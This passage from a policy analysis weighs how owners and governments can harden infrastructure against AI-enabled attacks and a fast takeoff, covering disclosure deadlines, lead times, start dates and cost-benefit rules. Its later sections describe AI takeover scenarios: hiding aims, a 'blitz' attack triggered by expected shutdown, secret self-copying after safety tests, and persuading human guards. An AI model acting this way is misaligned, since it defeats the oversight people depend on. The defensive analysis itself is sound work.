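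The flood of flaws may not last. Each repair removes one from existing code, and once the old flaws are gone, only newly introduced ones will remain to be found. But Faghani argues that companies change their software constantly, which keeps adding flaws. There is no sign in the public records that the stock is running out. Lbath and colleagues found that, in software whose age they could establish, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025.

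AI could shrink the stock of existing flaws more quickly by rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors. Google's use of these languages for new Android code helped cut memory errors from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. But that took six years, and Lbath and colleagues found that AI had so far converted programs of only a few thousand lines. The nearly flawless software Buterin envisions depends on converting far larger programs.

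Faghani also simulated attacks on an invented network of 260 systems in which a few hubs connect to many others, with AI multiplying findings eightfold. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which weakens the links between systems so break-ins spread less easily, gave 0.83, and the two together gave 0.62. Faghani concludes that segmentation can do more than faster repair in such networks, but in these results doubling repair capacity lowered risk more. Because the network is invented, we can learn little about a real company from either conclusion. The condition for a growing backlog is more useful, because a security team can check it against its own repair records.

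### Shorter deadlines for vendors

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the vendor a fixed time to repair it before they publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, long allowed 90 days. Willis (2025) describes a further 30 days for users to install the patch if the vendor met that deadline.

Keeping a flaw secret while it is being fixed assumed that nobody else would find it in the meantime. By one earlier estimate, other people rediscovered about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. AI has probably raised that figure, because people running similar models over the same code tend to find the same flaws. In 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found by an AI model as already public.

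In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero's deadline falls from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with exceptions for compelling security reasons.

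Past deadlines seem to have made vendors faster. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates. Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The team chose the two vendor examples to support its own policy, but the steady median just under the Zero Day Initiative's limit also suggests that vendors respond to deadlines.

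The main objection, raised by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, is that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one, which took 31.

Her figures show that volunteers can meet a 30-day limit when they receive a few well-documented reports. Hutchins is worried about a much larger number of reports, and maintainers have fixed 5% to 25% of bulk reports, which supports his concern. If finders kept sending reports in bulk and published them on day 30 regardless, attackers would gain a list of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic partly deals with this in its policy by promising to limit its reports to what maintainers can absorb and to suggest fixes where it can. Paying maintainers would help too, and Lbath and colleagues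 recommend spending more on review and patches than on finding further flaws.

The new limits also leave users less time to install patches, which usually takes them weeks. If a vendor takes all 30 days to release a patch, users have no time to install it before the details become public.

### Design, testing, consent, production and waiting periods

Outside software, more of the lead time consists of steps that AI can barely shorten. The next table divides the 36-month project into five parts. The durations and gains are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous to AI.

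| Step | Now | What AI could do | Assumed gain | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and paperwork | 9 months | Compare options, draft documents, check calculations | 10 times faster | 0.9 months |
| Testing | 6 months | Simulate, write tests, find the cause of failures | 2 times faster | 3 months |
| Consent | 6 months | Prepare applications and answer questions | None | 6 months |
| Legal waiting periods | 3 months | Nothing | None | 3 months |
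| Physical production | 12 months | Improve schedules and spot faults early | 1.2 times faster | 10 months |
| Total | 36 months | | | 22.9 months |

An AI model that did the design instantly would save less than one more month. If a government waived the waiting periods and cut consent to one month, the total would fall by 8 months to 14.9 months, compared with the 13.1 months that AI saves across the other steps.

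How much AI can speed up testing depends on what the test has to reveal. A computer can run ten thousand software tests overnight, but the 2020 COVID-19 vaccine trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease, and faster analysis would not have shortened that wait. Some faults appear only after months of wear or under heavy use. AI could still reduce the number of trials by choosing the most informative ones or by ruling out bad designs in simulation.

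AI could make the consent process longer. An AI assistant can write a permit application in an hour, but it can write an opponent's objections just as quickly, which would give officials more to read.

Physical production might become much faster once AI systems design and run factories. Building those factories will take time, though, so they are unlikely to help a city that needs a transformer within six months.

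### Fast adopters and slow defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take years to absorb a new technology. The AI Futures Project replies with cases where people started using AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also expects AI systems to need less real-world testing as they improve. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so driving does not inherently require the vast amount of practice that self-driving cars needed.

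This evidence supports the AI Futures Project's claim that individuals can adopt AI very quickly. For defence, though, the slowest organisations matter as much as the fastest, because they determine how widely protections are in place. A hospital where every doctor uses ChatGPT is still open to attack if nobody has updated its print server.

The AI Futures Project also suggests that AI companies with superintelligent systems could use them to influence officials and cut red tape. That help would arrive after the takeoff, when many defences would already need to be in place. An AI system that can talk officials out of their own rules would also be dangerous. The group accepts that industry has more barriers than office work, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, but it does not think these barriers are insurmountable.

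In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, which makes their position less reassuring than it first appears. If they are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, it will help attackers immediately and reach many defenders late. They still expect defenders to cope, partly because of their experience with older automated tools. Those tools have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained from them because they had better access to the systems under test.

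That history fits large software companies better than it fits a water company with no security staff. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this. They say defenders had a painful time before they caught up with the first internet worms, and they want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They say such a programme may be slow to arrive because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and decades of added procedure have given many people in the US government the power to block each of these.

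## Matching measures to takeoff speed and working out start dates

If government programmes take years to arrive, officials need to know which defences can be left until a crisis. The table below compares the main classes of measure, assuming that someone decides to act on day 0. Its figures are rough because they come from the cases and worked examples in earlier sections. A dagger (†) marks a class that is fast only if the groundwork already exists.

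| Measure | Time to availability | Time to deployment on one system | Coverage after three weeks | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed settings and disconnection † | None | Minutes | Every system the owner has listed | Most of the unlisted ones | Nearly all |
| Withdrawal of a hosted AI model † | None | Minutes | All its users, but no downloaded copies | Little, as open-weight models catch up | Little |
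| Shielding rules † | Hours | Seconds to minutes | About a fifth of websites, through one large filtering company | The same, plus new customers | The same, plus new customers |
| Updates pushed by the vendor † | Days to months | Hours to days | 40% to 80% | 65% to 90% | Nearly all supported machines |
| Patches that owners install | Days to months | Minutes to weeks | About 20% | About 80% | About 80% |
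| Withdrawal of browser trust † | Hours | Hours | Keys that few websites use | Keys behind a quarter of certificates, if Chrome's plan for March 2027 works | Any key, except on old devices |
| Emergency orders † | Hours to three weeks | As long as the ordered work takes | Work that existing staff and stock allow | Full compliance at 14% of agencies in one US case | Higher, if officials follow up |
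| New laws | Two to five years | Months to years more | None | None | A text in force, perhaps with a few duties |
| Trained staff † | 5–12 months for a junior analyst, 3–4 years for a line worker | Days | Existing staff on narrower tasks | The quickest new analysts | Several intakes of analysts, the first line workers |
| Respirators † | Days from stock, months from factories | Minutes | Whatever is in stock | 30 million of 50 million workers, at 5 million reusable respirators a month | All 50 million |
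| Replacement controllers | Days to years | About a day | 0.3% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Large transformers † | Days from stock, 18–48 months from a factory | About a week | Sites with a matching spare | Sites with a matching spare | Some sites whose owners ordered on day 0 |
| Highly secure data centres | Two to three years | Weeks to move one model in | Staff rules only | Staff rules and a cap on outgoing data | Perhaps the first full-scale buildings |

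Nine of the thirteen classes have a dagger because they can be deployed quickly only if the groundwork is already done. A water company can disconnect a pump in minutes only if it knows where the pump is and what else depends on the connection. An AI developer can withdraw a model quickly only if its staff notice the problem. Groundwork often costs little but takes a long time. US agencies, for example, have not finished listing their connected devices.

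The table leaves out the time people take to decide. The US government took two months to decide on faster patching deadlines and gave agencies another six to prepare, which together would overrun a six-month window. Governments can decide much faster, but owners can't plan around rushed decisions that change often. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos in 2026, then lifted the restriction at the end of June.

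Officials could save time by agreeing beforehand what would trigger each measure. That is difficult now because, as Somani and colleagues found, governments have no common framework for analysing a loss of control over AI, and experts disagree on which capabilities could lead to one.

### Latest start dates

The latest start date is the last day on which people can begin discussing a measure and still have it in time:

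latest start date = date of need − lead time − time to decide

Suppose defenders need a measure by 1 January 2029, its lead time is 36 months and the company takes six months to decide. The company would have to start work on the measure by 1 January 2026 and start deciding by 1 July 2025. If it first raised the idea on 1 December 2026, it would have the measure on 1 June 2030, 17 months late.

The next table uses the same date of need for cases from earlier sections. The decision times are assumptions, except for the patching deadlines.

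| Measure needed on 1 January 2029 | Lead time | Time to decide | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching deadlines for US agencies | 6 months | 2 months | 1 May 2028 |
| A junior security analyst | 12 months | 3 months | 1 October 2027 |
| A substation, with permits waived and a transformer in stock | 22 months | 6 months | 1 September 2026 |
| A fully trained line worker | 48 months | 3 months | 1 October 2024 |
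| A substation by the ordinary route | 46 months | 6 months | 1 September 2024 |
| EU design rules for new products | 63 months | 12 months | 1 October 2022 |

By December 2026, only the patching deadlines and the analyst were still possible.

An owner can postpone the expensive part of a project by finishing the cheap, slow steps early. If the electricity company already has its design, permits and a stored transformer, only 12 months of site work and 4 months of installation remain, so it can wait until 1 September 2027 to commit to building. By then it will know more about AI than it did when it applied for the permits.

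Defenders can also try to gain time before a defence is needed. The policy analyst Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Once one developer reaches a capability, the cost of copying it falls quickly. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In her view, developers could already foresee AI models that help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should already have begun.

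Delaying releases may gain little time. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that restricting access can gain a few months at most. Three extra months would move the latest start date of the 36-month project from 1 July to 1 October 2025, which would not help anyone who still hadn't started by then. The same three months could help a great deal with shielding rules, pushed updates and disconnection.

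### When nobody knows the date of need

Planners don't know the date of need, but they can still compare costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that defenders will need the measure during its working life, H the harm it would then prevent, and C its cost. Starting early is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose a group of electricity companies could buy and store spare transformers for €100 million. If attackers wrecked several substations, the spares would prevent €4 billion of losses. The companies break even if the probability of such an attack is 100/4,000, or 2.5%.

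| Chance of needing the spares | Expected harm averted | Gain or loss after the €100 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €20 million | −€80 million |
| 1% | €40 million | −€60 million |
| 2.5% | €100 million | 0 |
| 5% | €200 million | +€100 million |
| 20% | €800 million | +€700 million |

Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy the spares, so they don't have to settle their disagreement about AI first. If the spares cost €1 billion, the break-even chance would be 25%, and the two would reach opposite decisions. The break-even chance also depends on how well the measure works. If the spares fitted only a quarter of the damaged sites, H would fall to €1 billion and the break-even chance at the original price would rise to 10%.

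The companies could also wait a year before deciding. At 5% interest, waiting saves them €5 million. If there is a 10% chance that they learn during the year that they won't need the spares, it saves an expected €10 million more. But waiting also leaves them without spares for one extra year, at an expected cost of €4 billion times the chance of an attack in that year. Waiting therefore saves money on average only if that chance is below about 0.4%. If the transformers take three years to arrive, the extra year without spares begins three years from now, so a low risk of attack next year is not a reason to wait.

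The rule p × H > C works badly when H is enormous and p is a guess. If H is the end of civilisation, almost any project passes, including useless ones. To avoid this, planners should define p as the chance that the measure would change the outcome. If the budget can't cover every worthwhile project, they should begin with those that avert the most expected harm per euro.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the US government should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many later options open as possible. Early design work and permits keep options open cheaply, because the owner can still cancel.

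### The argument that hardening cannot matter

Some people think all this planning is pointless if a takeoff is fast. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The window between the warning and the attack will be short.
- Owners and governments will not have started the slow measures.
- The fast measures will not stop a superintelligent attacker.
- So hardening fails.

This argument is serious. Doubling the thickness of a medieval town's walls would not improve its chances against modern bombers, and the gap between people and a superintelligent system might be wider than that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because the defences would have to be good enough in every domain that matters.

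### Whether the window has to be short

The length of the window is uncertain, and on the gradual view of AI it could be years. Early attacks by weaker systems could also lengthen it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways an AI system might try to take over. In one, it works its way into the economy, hides its aims and strikes once people depend on it. In the other, called a "blitz", a system that is superhuman at hacking but poor at long-term strategy attacks early with whatever it has.

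An AI system might gamble like this if it expected its developer to shut it down or replace it within months, or if it overestimated its chances. A failed attempt would be an unmistakable sign of danger, and people could then start the slower measures. Others reply that a capable system would wait until it was sure to win, so people would see nothing until it was too late. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test in July 2026. This shows that AI systems can cause visible trouble early, but it is weak evidence about how a system with larger aims would behave.

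Toner accepts that her own strategy may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control. She thinks society's chances would be poor in that case. She says her argument covers people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

A short warning period is a problem only for measures that people put off until the warning comes. For example, a transformer already in a warehouse is just as useful with three weeks' notice as with three years'.

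### Whether the slow measures will be missing

The pessimists have a good case so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They argue that restricting AI companies is more tempting, because a president can do it alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Many officials also doubt that a superintelligent attacker will ever exist, so they are unlikely to spend much on stopping one.

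Yet some slow measures are under way. US agencies are removing unsupported edge devices, certificate lifetimes are falling, and phone makers have begun to ship memory tagging. These changes are mainly responses to ordinary criminals, spies and the prospect of quantum computers, and fear of superintelligence had little to do with them.

The argument is also circular as advice, because its reason for not starting slow measures is that people will not have started them. A forecaster can reasonably predict that governments will be late, but an official cannot use that prediction as a reason to refuse to order a transformer today, since ordering it would make the prediction slightly less true.

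Two papers from early 2026 urge the opposite course. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that threats from open-weight AI are still fairly limited, which gives societies a narrow window to prepare deliberately. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that resilience efforts can't grow until the necessary infrastructure and partnerships are built and funded. This applies to most of the classes marked with a dagger in the table above.

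### Whether fast measures would fail against a superintelligent attacker

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay on their RAND paper of the same name, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the idea that a superintelligent system would be nearly omnipotent, because it would still be limited by the mathematics of computation, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They hypothesise that engineers can use those limits to build reliable, though imperfect, safeguards, but say that researchers still have to test this.

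In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message while an AI system called AIvan tries to read it. At each stage, AIvan is assumed to have become more capable, and Alice and Bob add a layer of defense. If AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, they move the keys offline. They add metal shielding to block radio signals, then switch to quantum-resistant encryption. In the final stage, when AIvan may have discovered new physics, they use a one-time pad.

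A one-time pad is a truly random key as long as the message, which they use only once. Suppose AIvan intercepts six scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into ATTACK and another, equally likely, turns them into DEFEND. The interception therefore reveals nothing except the length of the message:

P(message | scrambled text) = P(message)

Greater intelligence does not help AIvan, because the information isn't there to find. But the proof covers only the message in transit, so AIvan could still read it on Alice's screen or talk Bob into repeating it. There is no equivalent proof for a city's water pumps, because they have to act on commands as well as keep secrets.

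Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that defenders should limit the risk from persuasion by requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, because persuasion is never certain to work and each attempt risks exposure. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of persuading any one guard and needs all four. If the guards decide independently, it succeeds with a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If half the guards who refuse also report the approach, each guard has a 35% chance of reporting it, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%.

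That calculation depends heavily on the guards being independent. If an argument that convinces one guard would convince them all, the chance of success stays at 30%. Even with independent guards, a system that could try 100 times would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once if nobody reported the attempts.

Critics of the RAND paper object that people have already beaten several of the safeguards it relies on. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection, and metal shielding does not stop someone from carrying a secret out of the room. This objection is strong against any single safeguard but weaker against several used together, though it does mean that existing safeguards are not enough.

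The other complaint is that the approach assumes a slow takeoff, because engineers would have to keep re-examining every safeguard as AI improved, which could take years. That is right about testing and installing the safeguards, but the mathematics does not depend on the speed of takeoff. Random keys that Alice and Bob exchanged by hand in 2027 would work just as well after a three-month takeoff. The complaint is therefore a better reason to start early than to give up.

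Even a defence that is excellent in most domains fails if an attacker can win in just one domain that is enough for a takeover. In their essay, otto.barten and Martin call this the single domain theorem. It is true almost by definition, and the hard part is finding out which domains are enough by themselves. They think attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, but call these estimates speculative. *Small models, big threats* suggests that attackers may have the advantage in biology because designing and releasing a pathogen may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population.

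The theorem does help planners set priorities. Suppose there are five such domains, and the defences have a 90% chance of holding in four of them but only a 20% chance in the fifth. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or 13%. Improving the four strong domains from 90% to 99% raises it to 19%, while improving the weak one from 20% to 60% raises it to 39%. If the weak domain is biology, money for air cleaning and respirators may do more good than more software patches.

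Defenders also have to obey the law. A private security company's AI system could protect its clients' computers but might have little legal power over the attacker's servers. Police could normally act only after a crime and inside their own country. A hostile system would ignore these limits, which is another reason to settle emergency powers early.

### What a partial defence buys

A defence can be useful even if a superintelligent system could eventually beat it, contrary to the argument against hardening. Security engineers generally rate locks and safes by how long they resist a burglar. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope that safeguards could "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions.

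Delay helps if the attacker needs longer to finish than defenders need to notice and respond. The PaperCut attacker sometimes took over a network within minutes. An extra barrier that took an hour to get through could have saved a company with someone monitoring alerts, but not one whose staff did not check them until Monday. A two-day delay would not have been enough for OpenAI, which needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

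Extra time can also help the attacker. During a fast takeoff, the AI system might improve more in a month than the defences do. The delay is then useful only if someone can use it to do something decisive, such as switching the system off while it still runs only on its developer's machines. This is hard in a shared data centre. Jackson (2026) notes in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that operators may struggle to tell one customer's misbehaving AI from everyone else's work. An operator who can only cut off the whole data centre will hesitate, so Jackson recommends investing now in ways to isolate a single customer.

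Making attacks take more resources works well against criminals, who move on to easier targets. It matters less against a superintelligent system with plenty of stolen computing power, but early on such a system may have little to spare, and using more could expose it. The essay by otto.barten and Martin imagines a logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself. Monitors notice unusual network traffic and computing use, and staff isolate the AI in time. The story illustrates how layers of defense could work together, but it isn't evidence that they would, because the ending is invented.

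A failed attack may be the most valuable result if it is public and someone recognises it as the work of an AI, because it would then give the world a widely accepted sign of danger. A government that had ignored the forecasts might respond by shutting down the model responsible and ordering factories to make respirators. But better defences might also lead a patient system to wait until it was stronger, and then there would be no early warning.

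Seth Herd takes a middle position in a comment on the otto.barten and Martin essay. He thinks defences like these apply to AI of roughly human ability, not to a system that can invent and plan at a superhuman level. He sees them as a stopgap that would make the world safer for months to years, which could still be crucial while people work on something better. He and the pessimists might agree about the eventual outcome but differ on whether that time matters, which depends on whether anyone has a plan for using it.

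### Measures that pay without a takeoff

The case against hardening considers only superintelligent attackers. Adding ordinary ones changes the sum. If p₁ and H₁ describe ordinary attacks, accidents and storms, and p₂ and H₂ describe a takeoff, a measure is worthwhile when

p₁ × H₁ + p₂ × H₂ > C

Even if the pessimists are right and H₂ is zero, the spare transformers are still worth buying if the chance of needing them after sabotage, a storm or a factory fault is above 2.5%. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the term "no regret" for investments that benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against an attack whether or not AI contributed to it.

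Jackson argues that resilience could even help a country or company that loses the race to build advanced AI. He describes four futures short of catastrophe, ranging from occasional small AI accidents to damage far greater than AI's benefits. In his illustration, the runner-up's losses from AI accidents are 5% lower than the winner's, and the runner-up eventually overtakes. With invented numbers, suppose each gets benefits of 100 a year from AI. The winner loses 90 to accidents and keeps 10, while the runner-up loses 85.5 and keeps 14.5. If the runner-up starts three years later, it catches up in total net gains just under ten years after the winner began.

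The result of Jackson's illustration follows from its assumptions, including that neither side's costs ever change, so it shows only that small differences in resilience can add up. It doesn't show how much resilience a given sum would buy.

A measure that benefits society overall may also not be worthwhile for the company that has to fund it. Jackson recalls a worry in the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks that firms would not invest in protection if a careless supplier could still expose them through a shared connection. A supermarket chain gains less from securing its refrigeration if its repair contractor remains vulnerable. Joint industry schemes or legal requirements can address this, but both take time to set up, so each has its own latest start date.

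The case for secure buildings to house AI models depends more on beliefs about takeoff than the case for any other measure in the table. The threat from ordinary criminals does not justify spending tens of billions of dollars on buildings that can withstand a leading state's best spies. Suppose the full-scale buildings cost $20 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm if a state tried to steal a dangerous model. They would be worth building only if the government thought the chance of such an attempt was above 10%. A small pilot site that cost $500 million and could hold a single dangerous model in an emergency might prevent $50 billion of harm, so it would be worth building if the chance was above 1%. A government that is unsure how fast AI will advance could build the pilot now and decide about the rest when it knows more.
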